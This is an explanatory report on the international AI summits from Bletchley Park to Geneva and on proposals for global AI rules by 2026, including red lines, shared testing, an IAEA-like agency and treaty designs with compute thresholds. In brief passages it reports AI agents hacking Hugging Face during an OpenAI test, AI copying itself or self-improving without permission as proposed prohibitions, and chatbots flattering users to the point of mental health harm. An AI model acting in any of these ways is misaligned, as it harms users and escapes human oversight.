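# A global summit on AI governance by 2026: the proposals and the record of earlier AI summits

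## The AI summits and the call for a global one by 2026

The AI summits are a series of international meetings where heads of government, ministers, company executives and researchers discuss how to govern artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three. Switzerland will host in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates in 2028. The series has no underlying treaty, fixed membership or permanent staff, and each host largely decides whom to invite and what to discuss.

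The AI summits originally dealt with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. This made the Bletchley Park summit narrower than the discussions of AI in general already under way at the United Nations, at the G20 group of large economies and at the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh lists three aims for Bletchley Park in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a 2025 commentary for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. They were to put the study of frontier AI's risks on a firmer scientific footing, to give the leading companies a place to present and improve their safety policies, and to begin cooperation on dangers that would cross borders. Later hosts widened the subject a good deal.

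### The series from 2023 to 2028

| Date | Place | Host | Countries | Main outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | 28, host included, plus the EU | Bletchley Declaration; British and American AI safety institutes; an expert panel to report on the science |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul and online | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Same invitation list as Bletchley Park | Seoul Declaration; safety commitments from 16 companies; a plan by 10 countries and the EU to link their safety institutes |
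| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris | France | UK, US and several other Bletchley participants did not sign | Summit statement; large investment announcements |
| 16–20 February 2026 | New Delhi | India | More than 100 present | New Delhi Declaration, with 91 endorsers by 24 February; a new set of company commitments |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva | Switzerland, with the UAE as co-chair | – | Planned theme: "Bridging Innovation and Trust" |
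| 2028 | United Arab Emirates | United Arab Emirates | – | – |

The country figures for Bletchley and New Delhi measure different things. The Bletchley figure is the number of governments that signed the declaration. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts it at 28 countries and the EU. Leaving out the host gives 27, and counting the EU as another party gives 29. The New Delhi figure is the number of countries with someone present. It comes from DeepLearning.AI's *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, which also puts attendance at hundreds of thousands of people. Fewer governments endorsed the summit's declaration. The Indian government announced 88 endorsers on 21 February 2026, including two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing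 the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

A government's endorsement of a summit declaration is weak evidence that it participated seriously. China endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, yet one participant said the Chinese presence was "almost nonexistent" because the schedule overlapped with Chinese New Year.

The gaps between summits have grown. According to CSIS, the participants at Bletchley Park planned to hold a summit every six months. Seoul followed in a little under seven months, Paris almost nine months after that, and New Delhi a year after Paris. Geneva will come sixteen months after New Delhi. When only two summits had taken place, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, counted the regular schedule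 among the series' main strengths. The longer gaps since then have weakened that claim.

It is debatable whether the summit series has become an institution. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency, said the summits had moved from ad hoc gatherings to "a more structured, recurring process". The summits do recur, but "structured" is harder to defend. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), an update of the Oxford memo, still found informal governance, agendas driven by the host and an improvised secretariat (the staff who keep records, prepare meetings and follow up on promises).

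Summit planning has improved in that hosts now come forward earlier. In June 2025 Switzerland's government said it intended to hold a summit in 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025). President Guy Parmelin confirmed the offer at the New Delhi summit the following February. At the same summit the Emirates announced that they would co-chair in Geneva and host in 2028, according to Sharjah 24's *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026). The Swiss have since chosen the Palexpo exhibition centre as the venue and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to shape the event, according to the Swiss communications office BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). They expect to spend almost six million francs, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève*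 (2026). This is a modest sum for a government, and it covers only the meeting, not any work that follows it.

### What a summit can do, and what it cannot

The AI summits offer the attention of leaders, a date that everyone knows in advance, and a chance for companies and governments to meet in the same room. They cannot make law, unlike an ordinary diplomatic conference, where officials can negotiate a treaty, often for years, that binds the states that ratify it.

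Leaders' attendance matters mostly because of the preparation it prompts. Once a head of government has publicly committed to a summit, the host needs results to announce and the guests would rather not come with nothing. Sherpas, the personal representatives who prepare a summit on a leader's behalf, do the bargaining. In the 2025 memo, Velasco and colleagues describe how sherpas use a summit's visibility to win commitments from participants. They also credit the early summits with giving safety teams inside AI companies more influence. The memo draws on a workshop with organisers of previous summits, and its authors include Google DeepMind staff, so this is partly the view of people close to the series. But the mechanism is plausible, and the Seoul summit is a concrete example.

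At the 2024 Seoul summit, governments persuaded companies to promise that they would publish their risk policies before the Paris summit. The deadline made this far more useful than a promise to publish "soon", because each company had a reason to finish before the same executives and ministers met again, and outsiders had a date on which to check. Some companies missed the deadline, and anyone could see which ones.

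Attention to the summits varies with the host and the year. Attendance fell at Seoul's "mini summit", where leaders met by video on the first day and digital ministers met in person on the second. The leaders of Brazil, France and Spain, among others, attended the New Delhi summit, while the United States sent Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser.

Access to companies was once the clearest difference between the summits and the UN, where only states are members. At Seoul, a select group of firms presented their safety measures to the leaders' session. The heads of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic attended the New Delhi summit. But by 2026 the UN was catching up. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to all 193 member states, first met in July with companies and researchers taking part, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*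 (2026). In September the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic testified before the Security Council, so a summit host can no longer treat the attendance of famous executives as an achievement in itself.

The lack of legal force also means that a summit cannot bind its successor. CSIS concluded after Seoul that the Bletchley Declaration had left AI safety "firmly entrenched as a top AI policy concern". Nine months later, in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance opened his speech by saying, "I am not here to talk about AI safety." By then both Britain and the United States had changed governments, and France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and shifted its focus towards innovation and investment. According to RUSI, participants hastily organised their own sessions on company safety policies in hotels around the city.

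Ó hÉigeartaigh writes as a disappointed member of the AI safety community, and someone who came to Paris for the investment news would describe the summit differently. But his main point has independent support. French officials had told CSIS the previous year that safety would be only one of five topics. Nothing agreed at Bletchley Park or Seoul could have prevented France from making that choice.

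### What a summit leaves behind

A declaration is the quickest kind of agreement for a summit to produce. Governments endorse the text, but it does not bind them in law or, on its own, oblige them to act. Its attraction is that this makes it easy to join. Countries can add their names after the summit ends, as three did within days of New Delhi, and rivals can endorse the same text. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) lists both the United States and China among the supporters.

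Companies can make voluntary commitments, which are public promises with no legal penalty for breaking them. The best-known are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit, signed by sixteen developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Samsung. They pledged to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) and to protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, from theft. Each also promised to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on which risks the company tests for and what it does when a model crosses a danger threshold.

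A scientific report works more slowly. The Bletchley participants set up an international panel of experts to summarise what researchers know about frontier AI. The panel published an interim version for the opening of the Seoul summit and a full one in time for Paris, where the organisers gave it little prominence. The report still came out because the experts had a task and a timetable that did not depend on the French agenda, and this independence is a large part of the case for such reports.

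Governments can also use a summit to announce a new body. At Bletchley Park, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that tests AI models and studies their risks. By the end of the Seoul summit, Japan, South Korea and Canada had said they would create their own, and ten countries and the EU had signed a statement of intent to have the institutes cooperate as a network. CSIS judged this one of Seoul's two substantive outcomes. An institute costs more than a declaration because it needs staff and yearly funding, which also makes it harder for governments to neglect.

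The last output is the next meeting, which matters because it can serve as a deadline for promises. The company promises made in Seoul had a deadline only because a summit in Paris was to follow. A summit cannot set such a deadline if the next host is unknown.

Summits also produce national and bilateral deals, some of them large. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in France during the Paris summit. On the sidelines in New Delhi, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains meant to counter Chinese AI efforts. India's accession arguably worked against the shared purpose of a summit whose declaration China endorsed. Such deals may matter more to the host than the declaration does, but anyone judging a summit as international coordination should count them separately.

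The other summit outputs can be judged by whether they still operate, with staff, money or a duty to report, after the host has moved on. Those that do are durable coordination mechanisms, meaning arrangements between governments or companies that keep working between meetings and after the government that started them has changed. A safety institute with a budget can meet this test, and so can a company's promise if the company has to report on it again and somebody reads the report. A declaration alone does not meet it, however many countries endorse it.

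The test is deliberately limited to staff, budgets and reports, which someone can still check two summits later. Influence is hard to measure and easy to claim in a closing press conference. The test can therefore miss an institute's loss of influence if it keeps its staff. It can also miss the value of a declaration that changes how ministers talk about a subject, even if the change may last only a year or two.

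### Where the 2026 deadline came from

No single document appears to have launched the demand for a global AI summit by the end of 2026, but the origin of the deadline is clearer. In September 2025, as the UN General Assembly opened, more than 200 prominent people published a call for red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that governments would agree to prohibit everywhere. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) described the signatories as political leaders, Nobel laureates and industry experts. They included senior staff and founders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025), and they wanted governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026.

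A summit need not produce an agreement, and governments could negotiate one through their ambassadors instead. The two ideas became confused because other appeals in the following year asked for global action in other forms. In March 2026, five former presidents and prime ministers joined eleven scientists, scholars and other public figures in The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026). It called for "a more inclusive global dialogue" with an essential role for the UN, and set no date.

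On 21 September 2026, the serving leaders of more than 20 countries joined in, urging binding safety measures for advanced AI, as AFP's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported. Their proposals included mandatory testing, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Two days later the Security Council heard from the AI companies, and the British and American governments, which had created the first safety institutes, took opposite sides. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said the United Kingdom would seek a single set of global safety standards when it leads the G20 in 2027. Kratsios answered that worries about control did not justify constraining AI "with new global governance structure", as Borenstein and Peltz reported for the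 Associated Press in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (2026).

Taken literally, the call for a global summit in 2026 was met. More than 100 countries sent representatives to the New Delhi summit in February, and the Global Dialogue in July was open to every UN member. Neither forum had another main session due before the deadline. The United Nations has scheduled the second Global Dialogue for New York in May 2027, a month before the next AI summit in Geneva.

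## Deciding what the summit should deliver

The host of an AI summit has to choose the summit's purpose before the venue or the guest list, because the purpose determines whose agreement the host will need. Governments, campaigners and researchers have proposed five main aims, which the table lists from least to most demanding.

| Aim | Who must consent | What would count as done |
| --- | --- | --- |
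| A shared assessment of risk | The governments that nominate experts and accept their findings | A published report, with a date for the next one |
| Common testing and incident reporting | The leading developers and their home governments | Governments accept each other's test results, and companies report serious incidents in one format |
| Red lines | The governments of countries that build frontier AI, above all the United States and China | Governments adopt a list of prohibitions, each with a way to detect a breach |
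| A standing international body | The member states, which also have to pay for it | A charter, a budget and staff at work |
| A treaty | Every state able to build the AI in question, often including its parliament | Enough states ratify, and inspections begin |

### A shared assessment of risk

A shared assessment is a common account of what frontier AI can do and what could go wrong. Governments can accept one without having to change their policies, so it is the easiest thing to agree on. At Seoul in 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed that frontier AI could pose "severe risks" if it gave non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The United States and India signed, but China did not.

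A summit that only commissioned another report would add little, because governments already have assessments. The expert panel set up at Bletchley Park drew on contributors from 33 countries for its January 2025 report. The UN now has its own Scientific Panel, whose 40 members assess evidence for the Global Dialogue. On 21 September 2026 the Scientific Panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). The warning came after AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face during a test run by OpenAI.

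The March 2026 declaration from The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, fits best under this aim. Its 16 signatories named three urgent areas: peace and security, human rights and the rule of law, and the environmental harm from data centres. They wanted discussions of AI safety to include its social, political and economic effects. But their main joint request was for a more inclusive dialogue grounded in science, which the UN arguably provided in July. A request this broad, with no deadline, attracts wide support but provides very little basis for judging a host.

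### Common testing and incident reporting

Common testing would let governments rely on each other's checks of a model. The most revealing tests need deep access to the model and often a security clearance, so a safety institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) therefore expect, in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, that institutes would have to recognise each other's results. In a small precedent, the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in 2024.

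The developers have to consent because they hold the models, and their home governments because they can block access. Other countries have less say, but they do have customers. In Bello (2026), in *Recommendations for the AI Impact Summit*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, told the New Delhi participants to use them. Bello's main recommendations to governments were to:

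- name a national contact point for AI safety, even without a safety institute;
- build the capacity to audit AI systems used within their borders;
- join other emerging economies in demanding safety documents and testing before release.

The institute made these recommendations alone and set no deadline for them. It also asked for more frequent summits, but the next gap between summits was longer. Its point about markets is still useful to a host, since countries that buy AI could act on it without waiting for the countries that build it.

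The request with the most political weight came in September 2026 from Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has the full text, in which leaders asked for three things:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by qualified outsiders with enough access to assess the risks.
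2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing arrangements and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

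The leaders set no deadline. They also addressed the request for mandatory testing to companies, although only governments can make a test mandatory.

The number of signatories varies by source and date. Finland's list of 21 September has 22 names but represents 20 countries and the European Commission, because both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed. On 22 September, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the Commission. Two days later, Aguirre wrote of 22 countries. The number may have grown, since the statement stayed open for endorsement, but Aguirre may also have counted names instead of countries. These differences matter less than the absence of the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India, none of which had signed as of 22 September.

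Britain, France and Japan did sign a related text seven weeks later. It came out of a meeting that President Macron hosted at the Élysée Palace on 9 November, separate from the Paris summit of 2025, and nine governments and nine companies endorsed it. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), they committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They were more cautious about incidents, recognising the value of stronger reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

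A shared framework for reporting AI incidents is the aim that a summit could most realistically achieve. The Paris signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, have already accepted the principle. They have not agreed on who will run the framework, which incidents companies must report, or how soon they must report them. A host could make those three points the whole agenda.

Common tests would still have limits. Small changes in a prompt's wording can alter a model's score considerably, and nobody can anticipate every dangerous ability. The British institute has itself said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Sharing test results would give governments useful evidence of the dangers testers find, but they should not treat a clean result as a guarantee of safety.

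### Red lines

Red lines are a bigger commitment for governments because each one rules something out permanently. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, and The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, run the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), the appeal that set the 2026 deadline. Its supporters want red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Over 200 prominent people had signed at the launch, and the signatories now include more than 300 such people and over 90 organisations. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not.

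The campaigners do not endorse any specific red line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Some of their examples are uses of AI, such as mass surveillance or giving it authority over nuclear launches. Others are abilities of an AI system, such as copying itself without permission or helping to develop weapons of mass destruction.

Governments often find it easier to agree on banning uses of AI than on banning capabilities. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, which probably didn't require either to give up anything he wanted. Bans on capabilities are harder because someone has to measure what a system can do. One proposed red line would prohibit AI systems that can significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. Before governments could enforce it, they would need to settle what "significantly"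 means and agree on a test. Without common tests, governments that adopted such red lines at a summit would have no way of knowing when a company had crossed one.

The companies' frontier safety frameworks offer a starting point. OpenAI's policy, for example, is to halt further development of a model with critical cyber-attack abilities until the company has specified adequate safeguards. But each company defines its own thresholds, and governments would have to harmonise them.

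It is unclear what would count as meeting the deadline. The appeal calls for a finished agreement with enforcement by the end of 2026, but the organisers' suggested timetable would only start the negotiating process by then. States were to endorse initial red lines in New Delhi in February and define them through the Global Dialogue in July. By December, either states would start work on a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing governments would launch treaty talks in a joint ministerial statement.

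The campaigners also argue that a few large powers cannot prevent an agreement. They cite the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which smaller states and civil society groups achieved without the biggest military powers. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a country that joins the mine ban gives up its own mines, whereas most countries have no frontier developer to restrain. Without the United States and China, a red-lines agreement would do little unless its members also kept models that violate it out of their markets. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market.

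### A standing international body

The Call for Control asks UN members only to "explore" an international institution and does not describe one in detail. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) does describe one, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The AI equivalent would spread the benefits of AI research, set safeguards and monitor whether countries follow them.

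Belfield expected the agency to grow out of existing arrangements. Safety institutes would first test models and strengthen their network. Governments would then agree on safeguards at the AI summits. After that, the agency would start monitoring compliance and pilot data centre inspections. A separate agreement would give countries a strong reason to take part, because only those with certified rules could import the most advanced AI chips.

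This incentive would work only if the countries that control the chip supply chain agreed to use it. Belfield built the idea on existing export controls, so in practice the United States would have a veto. The plan also assumes that frontier AI will keep needing huge, visible data centres. Belfield acknowledges that the case for it would be much weaker if developers found ways to build frontier AI with less computing power.

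The IAEA's history suggests that a host need not wait for a treaty. Scholefield and colleagues note that governments approved the agency's statute in 1956 and widened its mandate through the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. However, both superpowers belonged to the IAEA from its early days, and a comparable body for AI would have little to inspect without the United States and China.

### How a treaty could work

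One of the most detailed treaty designs comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that believes superintelligence (AI far smarter than humans at every mental task) could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. This is far more than any government has requested, but most of the difficulties the paper works through would arise in any treaty that limits AI development.

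Their agreement would work as follows.

1. **Trigger.** The treaty limits the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer may use to train a model. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP is illegal. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs approval and accepts monitoring. Below 10²² there are no restrictions. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so nobody could train another model on that scale. People could keep using existing ones.
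2. **Finding the chips.** Governments locate existing AI chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, intelligence work and inspections. They also track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because few companies make them.
3. **Watching the chips.** Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inside, inspectors check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones.
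4. **Restricting research.** The coalition bans research that would make general AI more capable or undermine the monitoring. Governments check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.
5. **Enforcement.** Members respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and could go further to disrupt a dangerous project.

The arithmetic behind the 16-chip limit works for the higher threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen H100s running at half their rated speed would need roughly two to four years to reach it, depending on numerical precision. But they could reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP in one or two weeks, so the coalition would partly rely on developers to report smaller training runs themselves.

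The main weak point is algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If this continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² FLOP, the level below which monitoring ends, in about 4.2 years (3⁴·² ≈ 100). A breakthrough could shorten that time. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

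The research ban is meant to prevent this erosion, but it looks like the hardest part to verify, because a better training method can fit in a short document, whereas chips are expensive physical objects that inspectors can count. The proposal relies on only thousands or tens of thousands of people having the skills to do such research, which will be less reassuring as AI systems do more of it themselves. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

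Scholefield and colleagues propose a milder version, a "conditional" treaty in which crossing a threshold leads to an audit instead of a ban. Safety institutes would examine the model during development, and governments would have to pause the work if the institutes found the risk unacceptable. Accredited private auditors could check the company's security and management. The design depends on tests that cannot yet show a model to be safe, and it needs both the United States and China to take part.

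Experts also disagree on where to set the trigger. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review put their main thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Some researchers in the same review doubt that a treaty is feasible soon, because of geopolitical competition and slow ratification. They would rather strengthen the existing mix of voluntary standards, institutes and summits. That is surely the right aim for a single summit, though leaders could use one to launch treaty negotiations.

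### The case against global rules

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" for governing AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He wanted to encourage the technology, "not rein it in", and to keep America's lead while watching AI closely. In this view, the United States can look after safety itself, and an international authority would mainly restrain the country that is ahead.

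The administration's alternative was an accord in which AI executives agreed to police themselves. They signed it at the White House a week after the speech, as Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) reported. The accord was "morally binding", which makes it voluntary.

One reply is that most governments are asking for much less than what Trump rejected. The leaders behind the Call for Control want common standards and shared incident reports, and have committed only to exploring an institution. Under the red-lines proposal, national governments would write the rules into their own laws and punish violations. The objection still applies to an international inspectorate with access to American data centres, which the red-lines campaigners suggest and most treaty designs require. Another reply is that domestic promises do not cover foreign developers.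 Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that AI executives' own warnings make international legal work urgent.

Leaders outside the United States also fear losing ground to rivals. At the same UN debate, Macron acknowledged that countries were racing to develop frontier models and said France intended to take part. The worry is reasonable. Scher and colleagues, who want a complete halt, estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

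This is a good argument against stopping alone, but a much weaker one against an agreement that binds both sides and lets each check on the other. The red-lines campaigners point out that governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War. But the biological treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it on a large scale. The Elders reject the claim that competition matters more than public safety. That statement of values will not reassure a government that expects its rival to cheat, though verification might.

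The outcome therefore depends heavily on Washington and Beijing. AI100, Stanford University's long-running study of AI, reached the same conclusion about rules on AI risks, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026). The article's headline, that five years of AI safety talks brought no progress, seems too harsh given the safety institutes and their joint tests, but it is fair about binding rules. There are some signs of movement between the two powers. In mid-September, AI topped the agenda for the next meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). A summit host cannot replace those talks, but it could give the two governments an occasion to meet and a text to discuss.

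A different objection is that rules agreed now will soon be obsolete. Critics of compute thresholds have strong evidence for this, because the link between computation and ability is an observed pattern that could change, and thresholds lose their meaning as algorithms improve. Some researchers who support thresholds think regulators should revise them every couple of months, much faster than diplomats usually work.

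The usual answer is to separate the lasting promise from the technical detail. States could agree on a general obligation in a framework convention, as they did for climate change, and leave the numbers to later protocols. In the conditional treaty, safety institutes would revise the threshold themselves. Some red lines need no number, such as a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, which would mean the same thing however models are trained. The drafters of a summit text should therefore answer the objection by naming the outcome to prevent and specifying who updates the measurements.

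### Whether the 2026 deadline has produced an agreement

In early December 2026, with less than four weeks left in the year, governments have not reached the international agreement that the red-lines campaigners asked for. The campaigners' account of progress up to the summer lists six workshops in five countries and contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries. Participants repeatedly raised the same six dangers, including loss of control, cyber-attacks and weapons of mass destruction. That suggests where governments might agree, but attending a workshop does not commit a government to a prohibition.

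The Paris declaration of November is the closest thing to an agreement, but it does not prohibit anything. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that it sets no shared risk limits and that CeSIA, which helps run the red-lines campaign, thinks it is too weak. Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies as signatories, while the Dutch government's list has nine of each. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

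Governments have also missed the organisers' more modest version of the deadline, since they have not opened negotiations on a general set of AI red lines. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that on 24 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was still asking countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to broker a global agreement through the G20 in 2027. Either plan would deliver a result at least several months after the original deadline.

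## Choosing where to hold it: the United Nations, a host country or a smaller group

Guterres wants governments to negotiate through the United Nations, while Burnham wants them to use the G20. The choice of venue largely determines who will come, how long an agreement will take and who has to carry it out. The table compares seven venues where governments discussed AI in 2026.

| Venue | Basis | Members or participants | Main result in 2026 | United States and China |
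| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global Dialogue | General Assembly resolution 79/325 | All 193 UN members | First session, with a proposal to link existing efforts | Both are members; the US sent an adviser |
| Bridgetown summit | Invitation from the UN and Barbados | About 150 people expected | A call to action, with no negotiated text | A US diplomat and Chinese experts expected |
| New Delhi summit | Invitation from India | More than 100 countries | A declaration with 91 endorsers | Both endorsed it |
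| G7 at Évian | Yearly meeting of seven rich democracies | Seven countries and the EU, plus guests | Nine declarations, one on children's safety online | US only |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Founding agreement | 29 signatories | The agreement itself | China only |
| Pax Silica | Non-binding declaration | 24 signatories | A 35-country statement favouring AI growth | US only |
| US-China dialogue | Agreement between two presidents | Two countries | A channel for AI incidents, with no public rules | Both |

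Organizers should compare the three options on legitimacy, speed and whether both the United States and China would take part. A venue has legitimacy if countries that did not draft a text there still accept the text as fair. The United States and China matter because they have most of the hardware. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to figures from the UN's Scientific Panel that Brookings cites. Washington is unlikely to restrain its own companies while Chinese ones remain unrestricted, even though an agreement without China would, on paper, still cover most of the world's frontier AI.

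### The Global Dialogue

World leaders promised the Global Dialogue in 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on managing digital technology, and the General Assembly created the Dialogue in resolution 79/325. The United Nations describes its mandate as bringing governments and other participants together for open and inclusive discussions on international cooperation, and to share best practices and lessons learned. The mandate does not let the Dialogue make rules.

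The mandate is also broad. It lists seven subjects, including safe AI systems, human rights, open-source software and the shortage of computing power in developing countries. The organisers sorted these into four themes, and frontier AI belongs mainly to one of them. A national host can spend two days on a single problem, but the Dialogue has to give time to all four themes.

Before the first session, the organisers spent six months consulting and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping countries develop, use and govern AI) first. Most other groups put safety first. The governments' choice is understandable, since most of them have no frontier developer to regulate and many lack engineers and computers. A host that brings only safety proposals to the UN will be asking most governments there to set aside their first priority.

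The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres told delegates that his priorities were safety, red lines, capacity and transparency, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. The United States took part only at working level. Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, spoke about economic growth and adopting AI. Roberto Viola, speaking for the EU, asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

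The Dialogue's main strength was its attendance. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a reprint of a UN News report. That figure is hard to reconcile with the New Delhi summit, where more than 100 countries were present five months earlier. If 111 countries were new, at most 82 of the UN's 193 members had discussed AI before. Guterres may have meant formal talks between governments, but the Dialogue almost certainly included some countries that had not attended the AI summits.

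The main idea from Geneva was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link the many existing efforts to govern AI without replacing them. The British foreign policy institute Chatham House thinks this could help countries outside the US-China rivalry agree on technical basics. Its commentary, *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), takes up a Costa Rican suggestion to aim for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Countries would use the same terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documents, compatible incident reports and tests that work in several languages. A developer that had shown it met one country's rules could use the same evidence in another.

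Chatham House likens the approach to the International Civil Aviation Organization and the World Health Organization. The comparison seems generous, because both bodies rest on treaties and have large permanent staffs, whereas Chatham House itself says the Dialogue of Dialogues could not bind the United States or China.

The most concrete result was probably a coalition of states and UN agencies to protect children's rights in the age of AI. The 5Rights Foundation, a children's charity that had led a campaign for it, announced the launch in *Leaders recommit to protecting children’s rights at first UN AI Summit*. At a private discussion organised by Brookings and its partners two weeks later, several participants saw the Geneva meeting as a partial success. Others thought the talks had stayed abstract and saw no clear way forward.

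The General Assembly has authorised only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. In January 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* proposed a roadmap for an "Annual Global Dialogue", but nothing yet guarantees a third year. The New York session will coincide with a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, which is the obvious moment for governments to extend the mandate. A new secretary-general will be in office by then, because Guterres leaves at the end of December. His successor cannot abolish the Dialogue alone, since the General Assembly created it, but Chatham House worries that it could slip down the UN's list of priorities.

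### The Scientific Panel's first report

The Scientific Panel's 40 members come from all five UN regions. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who also leads the expert report that began at Bletchley Park, and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel peace laureate. They presented the Panel's first annual report in Geneva in July.

The report covers seven fields, from the science of AI to its effects on children, jobs and democracy. The Panel linked severe mental health harms to chatbots' tendency to flatter users. It also found more than 40 types of AI governance instrument in use worldwide, most of them voluntary and at company level. The Panel argued that countries need the capacity to influence how others develop AI, as well as access to it.

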